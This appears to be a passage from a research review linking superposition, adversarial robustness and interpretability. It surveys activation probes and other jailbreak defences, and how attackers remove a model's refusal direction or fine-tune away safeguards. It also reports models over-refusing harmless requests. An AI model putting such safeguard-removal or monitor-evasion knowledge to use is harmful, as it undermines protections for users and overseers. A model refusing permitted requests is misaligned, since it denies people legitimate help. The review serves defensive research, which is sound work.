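Gorton and Lewis then trained similar networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same feature frequency, these networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped one another about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Gorton and Lewis describe this as the first demonstration that robustness affects superposition, but Elhage and colleagues had already tried adversarial training briefly and found that it reduced superposition. They needed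 attacks as large as 80% of the input's length to eliminate it. Gorton and Lewis add that robust networks were often harder to attack than their features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis looked for evidence in real networks using four versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. One was trained normally, and the other three were trained adversarially against progressively larger changes to the images. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder's error in reconstructing the network's activations as a proxy for superposition. More superposition should increase this error because the autoencoder has more features to model, more of them are active at once, and they are harder to tell apart. Autoencoders limited to 8, 16 or 32 active features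 reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

Lower superposition was the only explanation they could think of for this, but activations that vary along fewer directions could also explain it. Suppose that one layer's activations vary along 100 perpendicular directions and another's along only 30. Neither layer has any superposition, but an autoencoder limited to 32 active features will reconstruct the second layer more accurately. Adversarial training makes a network ignore many changes to its input, so it could plausibly reduce the number of directions along which its activations vary.

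Gorton and Lewis also counted active features during an attack. In the last stage of ResNet-18, an ordinary image activated 126 autoencoder features on average, compared with 351 after a multi-step attack but only 128 after a weaker single-step attack. The increase to 351 is what one would expect if attacks succeed by activating many interfering features at once. However, it might take more features to describe any unfamiliar activations, whatever caused them. Testing images that are unusual but not adversarial would help distinguish these explanations.

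The extra features are probably related to the attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) took a larger image model and replaced its activations on attacked images with an autoencoder's reconstructions, one layer at a time. The model still misclassified at least 89% of the images, so the autoencoder's features must have captured most of what made the attack work.

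### Networks that gain features as they become robust

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different result with a different measure. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and add up how strongly each of its features activates over many inputs. Dividing by the total for all features gives each feature's share, *pᵢ*. The number of effective features is

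F = exp(H(p)), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and their measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, where *N* is the number of neurons in the layer. *H* is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. If a layer of two neurons uses four features equally, F = 4 and ψ = 2. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6 and ψ about 1.3. Rarely used features therefore count for less. By this definition, a layer has superposition if ψ is above 1. In toy networks, where the true amount is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

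Bereska and colleagues used the measure to test whether adversarial training always reduces superposition, and found that it doesn't. They trained several types of network on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. When a network had only two classes to tell apart, adversarial training increased its number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, the number usually fell, by up to 60%. Making the network larger had the opposite effect to adding classes. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features regardless of the number of classes, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

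A single network could show both effects. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to fourfold. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its normal width, the gain in the late layers disappeared. They suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features for defence, while a network short of capacity has to drop some. Several results don't fit this explanation neatly. For example, mild adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features while stronger training reduced it, which they can't explain.

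The conflict with Gorton and Lewis is smaller than it looks, partly because the two studies use different measures and could both be right about the same network. Reconstruction error depends mostly on how many features the network needs for one image, while *F* depends on how many it uses over the whole dataset. Suppose an ordinary network uses 100 features equally often, with 30 active on a typical image, and a robust network uses 400 equally often, with 8 active. The robust network has four times as many effective features, but an autoencoder limited to 16 active features would reconstruct its activations more accurately than the ordinary network's.

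A rise in *F* also doesn't necessarily mean that features overlap more. Bereska and colleagues used autoencoders with four features per neuron, so *F* could not exceed 4N. If adversarial training multiplied a layer's effective features by four, the layer must have started with at most one per neuron, which means it had no superposition by their definition. After training, it may have had a lot of superposition, or it may only have made fuller use of its neurons.

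The difference in datasets could help reconcile the two studies. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the same ResNet-18 has much less spare capacity on ImageNet. Bereska and colleagues' theory predicts a loss of features in that case, which is the direction Gorton and Lewis report. The two studies agree on the early layers despite using different datasets, so they disagree only on the late layers, where either the measure or the dataset could explain the difference. Applying both measures to the same networks would show which, but neither study did this.

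Bereska and colleagues refute the idea that a network has to represent fewer features to become robust. Their result also complicates the explanation of why robust networks are easier to interpret. If having fewer features were the only reason, the wide networks that gained features should have become harder to interpret. Bereska and colleagues suggest that those networks may instead have replaced unreadable features with richer ones that make more sense to people, but they did not measure interpretability.

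### Which features adversarial training removes

Where adversarial training does reduce superposition, the reason may have little to do with overlap. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) returned to toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. One experiment imitated robust and non-robust features by multiplying the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four feature frequencies tested. Networks with ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those frequencies.

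The set-up made this striking match likely. When each feature is present 10% of the time, a typical input contains about three of the 30 strong features, each with a value between 5.4 and 6, which gives the input a length of about 10. The attacker may change the input by 10% of the average length, or about 1. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker's change can be several times larger than any weak feature, and the network gains almost nothing by trying to preserve such features. Real non-robust features may be much harder to separate from robust ones. Elimadi also found that networks dropped more features under adversarial training than under ordinary training when all the features were equally strong, but chose the range of frequencies because the effect appeared consistently there. When features were present 2% of the time or less, networks kept all of them under both kinds of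 training.

Elimadi's explanation is that adversarial training makes the network drop features that an attacker can easily change, so it has fewer features to fit into the same space, and they overlap less. If this were the only cause, superposition would fall even if interference had never helped an attacker. The finding that adversarial training reduces superposition is therefore weak evidence that superposition makes networks fragile. Experiments that change superposition and then measure robustness provide better evidence, but Gorton and Lewis could do this only in toy models.

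If superposition causes fragility, a method that interpretability researchers develop to reduce it should also make networks more robust. But if superposition is only a by-product of fragile features, the same method might make a network easier to interpret without making it harder to attack.

### Missing evidence

Nobody has directly changed the amount of superposition throughout a real network, with everything else held fixed, and measured the effect on robustness. Stevinson and colleagues came closest, by controlling the overlap at one point in an image classifier. They started with toy networks that had to decide which class had the most evidence. With as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no attack that changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1%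 for eight. The attacks also closely matched those predicted from the overlaps.

They inserted a narrow layer into real classifiers, just before the final classification. With ten classes, the directions for the classes must overlap heavily if this layer has two dimensions, but can be nearly at right angles if it has ten. The overlap shaped the attacks. For instance, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", in line with how those classes overlapped. Across many attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on these other classes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

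However, removing most of this overlap did not make the classifier robust. Going from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on unaltered images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the network with two dimensions still got about 20% right afterwards, and the network with ten only about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attacker will exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary. The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect from superposition in the classifiers' earlier layers, which could have had plenty of it.

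A broader intervention would discourage overlap in every layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, Bereska (2024) proposed training networks with penalties that favour less entangled features, then testing both robustness and interpretability. A year later, Bereska and colleagues still listed such interventions as future work. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is one candidate, because *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that it can change the degree of superposition in toy models. But in the image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay compressed the activations into fewer dimensions and made the overlap between classes a better predictor of attacks. Weight decay also changes much else about a network, so a change in robustness would be hard to attribute to superposition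 alone.

There is even less evidence from language models, and most of it comes from one small model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same text, with or without adversarial training. The attacks changed the numbers that represent words inside the model, not the words themselves. In the main comparison, the adversarially trained model's prediction error rose by 0.36 under attack, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary model. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the adversarially trained model's activations with 2.65% less error than the ordinary model's.

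Elimadi then compared how the two models complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Anna". Both models chose the right name more than 99% of the time. The robust model had 26% fewer autoencoder features active at the relevant words. Elimadi also looked for each model's circuit, meaning a set of internal connections that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. The test ranks the connections by importance, keeps the top ones, and gives all the others the values they would have if the names in the sentence were swapped. These are the numbers of connections, out of 32,491, that each model needed:

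| Share of the behaviour reproduced | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Adversarial training made the circuit eight times smaller when it had to account for nearly all of the behaviour, but brought no advantage when a rough account was enough. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other robust models that passed the same checks, and in a pair trained on different text. If a smaller circuit is easier to explain, robustness makes interpretability work more valuable here. However, the robust model performed worse on a task that required choosing a year later than a given one, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.67 for the ordinary model.

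The study provides less evidence about superposition. Using a measure that doesn't depend on an autoencoder, Elimadi found that the robust model's activations varied mainly along fewer directions. This confirms that the activations were simpler, but it also means that autoencoders could have reconstructed them better even if the features overlapped just as much. The same may be true of the ImageNet classifiers that Gorton and Lewis studied. Since the attacks were not made of text, the results don't show whether superposition is related to jailbreaks, or whether resistance to jailbreaks makes the large language models now in use easier to interpret.

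None of these experiments tested whether lower superposition helps people understand a network. They measured reconstruction error, effective features and circuit size, all of which could improve without anyone understanding the model better. Even if a circuit has 2,000 connections instead of 16,000, a researcher still has to work out what those connections do. A direct test would give researchers matched networks with more and less superposition, then compare how well their explanations predict each network's behavior on new inputs or after a change to its internals.

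## Using a language model's internals to defend it

Developers already use the activations of large language models to resist jailbreaks, although research on superposition has yet to produce a defence for these models. Developers have three main methods. Probes monitor the activations and flag those that look harmful. In latent adversarial training, developers disturb the activations during training so that the model learns to behave well despite the disturbance. Circuit breakers train the model so that its activations are disrupted when it starts to produce something harmful. The evidence for probes is the strongest, because several companies have tested them at scale and Google has deployed them in its Gemini models.

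### How a probe raises an alarm

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations *h* for each one. The simplest probe turns this list into an estimated probability that the text is harmful:

p = σ(w·h + b).

The weights *w* set how much each activation counts, *b* is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe on a layer with two units has w = (4, −2) and b = −1. Activations of (0.9, 0.2) give 3.6 − 0.4 − 1 = 2.2, so *p* is about 0.90. Activations of (0.1, 0.7) give −2, so *p* is about 0.12. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first. Training the probe adjusts *w* and *b* using labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged.

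Probes add little computation because the language model already computes the activations they use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

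A probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it has to score each token before the answer is complete, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards *p* = 0.5 on the shared beginning, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe can then score the beginning as harmless without a penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot to the training loss. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger the alarm by itself.

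They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a small language model trained for the same job, and almost as well as one three times that size. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language models did.

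### Why developers add a second check

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged requests are harmful. A developer who refused every flagged request would turn away about 11 harmless requests for each harmful one.

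In a cascade, a more expensive check runs only on the requests the probe has flagged, which here are about 0.11% of traffic. If this second check costs one cent per request, the developer pays about $11 instead of the $10,000 it would cost to check every request. If it confirms 95% of the real cases and clears 99% of the false alarms, the system refuses about 86 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, so roughly 90% of its refusals are justified.

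The second check doesn't run on the ten harmful requests that the probe missed. A developer can reduce these misses by lowering the probe's threshold. If the probe then catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones, the second check has to process 46 times as many requests to catch at most nine more attacks, but those requests are still only 5% of traffic.

A cascade also works better if the two checks make different mistakes. If the same harmless inputs set off both checks, the second will clear far fewer than 99% of the false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a language model's than two language models' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the small language model's stopped more attacks than using either alone or pairing two language models. Activations therefore seem to provide some information that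 a classifier trained on the same data does not get from the text.

### Results from the companies

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Anthropic's safeguards. The oldest checked the prompt and the answer separately. The second used one language model to read the answer together with the prompt, which made attacks harder to disguise but required more compute. The third used a cascade of two language models, and the fourth replaced the first model in the cascade with a probe. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

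| Safeguard | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the probe reduces cost is strong. In the third version, the first language model accounted for about 77% of the cost, and the second read about 10% of traffic. Removing the first would reduce the cost from 27.8 to about 6.4. The probe sent only 5.5% of traffic to the second check, which reduces the cost further to about 3.5. The probe therefore accounts for the whole saving between the last two versions.

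The evidence that the probe made the system more robust is weaker. At the third version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up one or two high-risk jailbreaks, so finding one does not show an improvement. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic organised the testing. But nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the fourth version in about 1,700 hours of attempts, while experts outside the paid programme did find such jailbreaks for the third.

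Google DeepMind's results show how much depends on the probe's design. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt, which fails if the harmful part is short. If 10 tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94 and the prompt looks harmless. The probe they selected for further experiments instead computes a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest, which would be 5 in this example. They compared both with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they instructed to classify the same prompts:

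| Result | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
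| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe did well on known jailbreaks but missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks, twice as many as Flash. Kramár and colleagues' overall measure penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. On this measure, Flash had an error of 2.04% and one of their probes had an error of 2.50%, though they write that this probe outperformed all the language models. A cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error were wide. Engels has since written that a language model is usually the better choice for classification, with exceptions such as when efficiency matters.

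The most recent results come from the company Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used more than a million labelled passages, most from long sessions in which an AI agent used software tools, to train a probe that keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The two were nearly equal at recognising that a session contained harm (94.1% and 92.6%), so the probe was mainly better at locating it. The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained for this task, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions.

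The probe raised a false alarm in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users, and Kimi K3 did so in 0.03%. If 1 session in 10,000 were harmful, the probe's false alarm rate would mean that fewer than 2% of its flags were correct, so each flag would still need a second check. High accuracy in offline tests can mislead in other ways too. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites evidence that acting on an accurate critic model's warnings can make an AI agent less successful.

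Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Reflection's language model, Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attempts succeeded. With it, 0.56% succeeded without being flagged, although 16 of the 88 harmful tasks still had at least one unflagged success. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test does not measure how well the probe would resist an attacker trying to evade it. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when the probe shared a processor with the model, and by 0.6% when the probe had an extra processor to itself.

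Whether a probe and another defence are complements depends on what the developer values. Suppose that refusal training and a probe each stop 90% of attacks alone and 99% together. Adding the second defence stops only another 9% of attacks, so the two are substitutes if V is the share of attacks stopped. But a developer who will not release a model unless its safeguards stop 98% of attacks needs both, which makes them complements. Cost can also make defences complements. In Anthropic's comparison, reading the whole exchange made the safeguard more robust but also more expensive, and the probe made it affordable.

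### Training that changes the internals

A probe leaves the guarded model as it is, while latent adversarial training and circuit breakers change the model itself. Latent adversarial training moves the attack from the input to the activations. Let *h*(*x*) be the activations at one layer for a prompt *x*, let *g* be the rest of the network, and let *y* be the desired answer, such as a refusal. Training aims for

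min over weights, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss(g(h(x) + δ), y).

The inner step finds the disturbance δ, no larger than ε, that most damages the answer. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model still answers correctly. The worst disturbance is easier to find than the worst prompt because activations can change by any small amount, whereas text can only change a token at a time. It may also represent attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But some disturbances may not correspond to any possible text, in which case the model learns to resist attacks that no user could make.

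According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), Stephen Casper and others reported in 2024 that latent adversarial training made models significantly more robust to unforeseen failures, including new attacks and behaviours planted behind a secret trigger. Abbas and colleagues independently tested the method against one white-box attack, which removes a direction in the activations associated with refusing. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta. One had only its standard safety training, one had adversarial training on its embeddings (the numbers that represent words at the model's input), and one had latent adversarial training at the fourth layer.

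Abbas and colleagues first attacked each model with a direction computed from its own activations, using 520 test requests. Under this attack, the model with embedding training refused 38.1% of the requests, the standard model 20.4% and the model with latent adversarial training 16.9%. The margins of error for the last two overlap, so latent adversarial training did not clearly weaken the model against this attack, but it did not help either. It did give some protection when the direction came from the standard model. Anyone who can download a model can compute the direction from it, so the first result is more relevant to openly available models.

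Circuit breakers are intended to stop a model from continuing once it has begun to produce something harmful. The developer runs harmful text through the original model and the model being trained, and penalises any similarity between their activations. If the original activations are (3, 4), training might turn them into (4, −3), which is at right angles, so the later layers no longer receive what they need to continue the harmful text. On harmless text, the developer penalises any difference instead, so that the model stays useful.

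*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) confirms that the activations change as intended. When the modified Llama 3 8B was given the start of a harmful answer as if it had written it, its activations diverged sharply from the original model's, starting at the tenth layer. A probe could detect this change and stop the answer, so probes and circuit breakers could work together. But the change in activations does not show how many attacks circuit breakers stop, or whether an attacker could get around them.

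Independent research gives reason to be cautious about training-based defences in general. Kramár and colleagues chose to monitor prompts because they read a 2025 study by Nasr and others as showing that current training techniques do not make models refuse robustly enough. They add that their own probes do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Whether these successes belong to interpretability

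A probe can work without anyone knowing what the weights *w* mean. Barez and colleagues discuss probing as part of interpretability, but separately from mechanistic methods. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) points out that high probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe has found. A probe might detect jailbreaks from an odd writing style that has nothing to do with how the model decides whether to refuse.

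Most of the improvements in deployed probes came from ordinary machine learning. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, to design probes, and one of them did about as well as the best human-designed ones. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe kept improving as they added training data, up to about a million passages. Neither result required explaining how the language model works.

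Researchers can test whether understanding a model's internals improves probes by comparing plain probes with probes built on the features of a sparse autoencoder. If those features match the properties that matter, the probes built on them should need fewer training examples and work better on unfamiliar data.

Some evidence suggests that probes on autoencoder features can work better than probes on raw activations. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector of personal information, such as names and addresses, that the interpretability company built for the Japanese firm Rakuten. Goodfire had to train the detector on invented messages for privacy reasons. Both kinds of probe worked on such messages, but the autoencoder version did considerably better on real ones, and Rakuten deployed it. An OpenAI study, *Investigating task-specific prompts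 and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), also found that autoencoder-based probes beat plain ones when little computing power was available for monitoring.

But the result surprised Goodfire, because earlier studies had found that autoencoder features usually brought no improvement and often did worse on unfamiliar data. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including a smaller dictionary of features and a larger gap between training data and real data. Its autoencoder probes also did no better than plain ones on English text alone, and a smaller language model that it had trained for the task matched or beat them on real messages. In an interview on the Latent Space podcast, Goodfire staff discussed why autoencoder features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting harmful intent. Goodfire also sells interpretability tools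 and ran this test itself. Finding personal information is easier in one respect than stopping jailbreaks, since nobody is trying to fool the detector.

Even if features don't improve a detector's accuracy, they could still be useful if they let people check what it relies on. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built *LLMSymGuard*, a safeguard made of explicit rules such as "block the prompt if at least eight of these features are active on the same token". Their best rule caught 78.8% of attacks on a small Llama model but also blocked 21.6% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard, a conventional safeguard of similar size, caught only 39.2% of attacks but blocked no harmless prompts. Although the rules are easy to read, the features are less so. Only 134 of the 8,192 features were active enough and responded to meaningful words, and all 134 responded to several kinds of harm.

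Attempts to trace a jailbreak through the model have so far produced even less protection. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) mapped how features influence one another in Llama 2 7B, with and without an attack. Four of 30 attack prompts succeeded. For each of those four, they switched off the three features that seemed most responsible, but the attack still worked. They suggest that the attacks depend on many pathways at once. These results do not support the abstract's claim that such interventions improve robustness, though four cases are too few to show that the approach cannot work.

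Probes can reasonably be counted as a success for interpretability, because researchers developed them to find out what networks represent, and they recover information that is hard to get by asking the model. When Goodfire asked the 8-billion-parameter model in its detector to find personal information, the model scored 51% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A probe on the same model's activations scored 96%. A stricter view, also reasonable, is that interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour, and that a probe is just a classifier with unusually good inputs.

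The strict reading is more useful for deciding what to fund. Results from Anthropic, Google and Reflection show that defences with access to activations need less compute and sometimes work better. These results do not show that a better explanation of the model would improve the defences further. The closest test of this is the work on sparse autoencoders, which has had mixed results. A funder who wants more robust models therefore has good reason to pay for research on probes, but less reason to expect as much benefit from research on mechanisms.

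### Whether robustness training makes language models easier to read

Adversarial training often gave image classifiers clearer gradients and more recognisable features. Abbas and colleagues looked for a similar effect in how Llama 2 7B represents refusal. They paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and computed the difference in activations for each pair. Then they used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The first direction would account for 100% of the variation if all the differences lay along a single line, and for 2% if they were spread evenly over 50 directions.

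| Training | First direction | Second direction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | about 54% | about 20% | about 74% |

Latent adversarial training thus concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions. Abbas and colleagues had expected the opposite, since disturbing the activations might have spread the representation out. They conclude that a single direction now describes refusal better, but the figures only partly support this. The first direction's share of the difference rose by about 5 percentage points, while the second's rose by about 15. The first direction was ten times as important as the second in the standard model but less than three times as important after latent adversarial training, so the second now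 matters too much to ignore.

The attacks provide better evidence than these percentages. Removing the direction computed from the model with latent adversarial training lowered refusals in all three models, and by more than removing directions from the other sources did. Latent adversarial training therefore seems to have made the direction easier to identify accurately, which would help both researchers studying refusal and attackers trying to switch it off.

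Adversarial training on embeddings instead left the representation of refusal slightly less concentrated than before. Elimadi found that similar training simplified the activations of GPT-2 Small. The two results are compatible because Elimadi measured activations on general text, while Abbas and colleagues measured only how activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. A model's activations could become simpler overall while its representation of refusal became more spread out.

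The evidence for the reverse link in large language models is therefore thin. Abbas and colleagues studied one behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Only one of the two kinds of robustness training concentrated the model's representation of that behaviour. They did not test whether the result would hold in a larger model, or whether the more concentrated representation was easier to explain.

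## What interpretability research gives to attackers

The dual-use argument, that interpretability research helps attackers as well as defenders, has four premises:

1. Interpretability research locates the parts of a model on which its safety behaviour depends.
2. Researchers publish what they find.
3. Some attackers have the access they need to use it.
4. Those attackers have no equally cheap method that works without it.

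If all four premises are true, the research helps attackers, though it might still do more good than harm because defenders read the same papers. Researchers clearly publish their work, and the best evidence for the first premise is a discovery from 2024. The premises about access and easier methods are more doubtful, and their truth depends on whether the attacker has the model's weights.

### The refusal direction

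In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models, which anyone can download, from five families and with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, refusal depended largely on a single direction in the activations. When the researchers removed that direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction affects what the model does, which a probe's accuracy alone would not show.

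Removing the direction did little other damage. Nearly all scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within the margin of error. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because some of its questions are close to topics that models tend to refuse.

The finding only partly explains refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and reports a different direction for each, although steering a model along any of them has much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, cites evidence that a family of directions can control refusal. The original title is therefore too strong, but the safeguard is still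 vulnerable because an attack can work without a correct theory of refusal.

The same research is useful for defence. *Minionese* also cites evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and may still register a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. A monitor could look for that signal. Arditi and colleagues examined one jailbreak on one small model and found that it reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests. This partly explains why the jailbreak worked, but a single case is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

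Later researchers have used analyses of models' internals to strengthen attacks, as Brugere, Jiang and colleagues describe in their review of the field (*INSEP*, 2026).

### Defences that the finding prompted

The finding also led to new defences. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes one that spreads refusal over more of the text. Removing the refusal direction from undefended models cut their refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points, to as low as 14%. After the same removal, the defended models still refused more than 90% of the time. The defence lowered their scores on a knowledge test by only about 1%.

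Brugere and colleagues, who work at JPMorgan Chase, tried to remove the signal that the attack relies on. In an ordinary model, harmful and harmless requests lie far apart along the refusal direction. The researchers measure this separation as

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the two kinds of request along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances. If the averages are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1, *d* is 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 4.5 and 3.5, *d* falls to 0.5 and the two groups largely overlap. The training also penalises changes in what the model refuses and answers, so refusal has to come to depend on something other than this direction.

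On a 7-billion-parameter model, this defence reduced the average harmfulness of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.80 to 0.05 after the original attack and from 0.85 to 0.17 after an automated version. A low harmfulness score can be misleading, however. With one older defence, another model scored 0.003 but also refused 86% of harmless test questions. Brugere and colleagues therefore combined safety, answer quality and general knowledge in one score. Averaged over eight models, this score was 0.80 with their defence, 0.56 with the best of six earlier defences and 0.47 with no defence. Each earlier defence did worse than no defence on at least one model.

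They did not test attackers who retrain the model, or who adapt their search for the direction to the defended model. Making the two groups overlap could also make some probes that detect harmful requests less accurate, because those probes rely on the same kind of separation. A probe might still find harmfulness along other directions.

By the test for complements, the finding made this robustness work more valuable, but partly because it created the danger that the work addresses.

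### Attackers who hold the weights

How much a finding helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Uplift is the attacker's success with the knowledge minus success without it, at equal cost:

U(c) = S₁(c) − S₀(c).

Here *c* is the attacker's budget, S₁ is the success rate with the knowledge, and S₀ is the success rate of the best method without it. If an attacker with $5 succeeds 80% of the time with the knowledge and 30% without it, the uplift is 50 percentage points. If an attacker with $500 can reach 80% either way, the uplift at that budget is zero. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) similarly argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it themselves.

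Anyone who has a model's weights can use knowledge about its internals, but they can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards without any understanding of how refusal works. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences. On every model, at least one kind raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while preserving at least 90% of the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The most effective kinds were all forms of fine-tuning. They also worked on a model that one of the five defences had trained to keep refusing without its refusal direction.

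Methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model, instead of teaching it to refuse, have had the same problem. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning could undo leading methods of this kind within 16 training steps.

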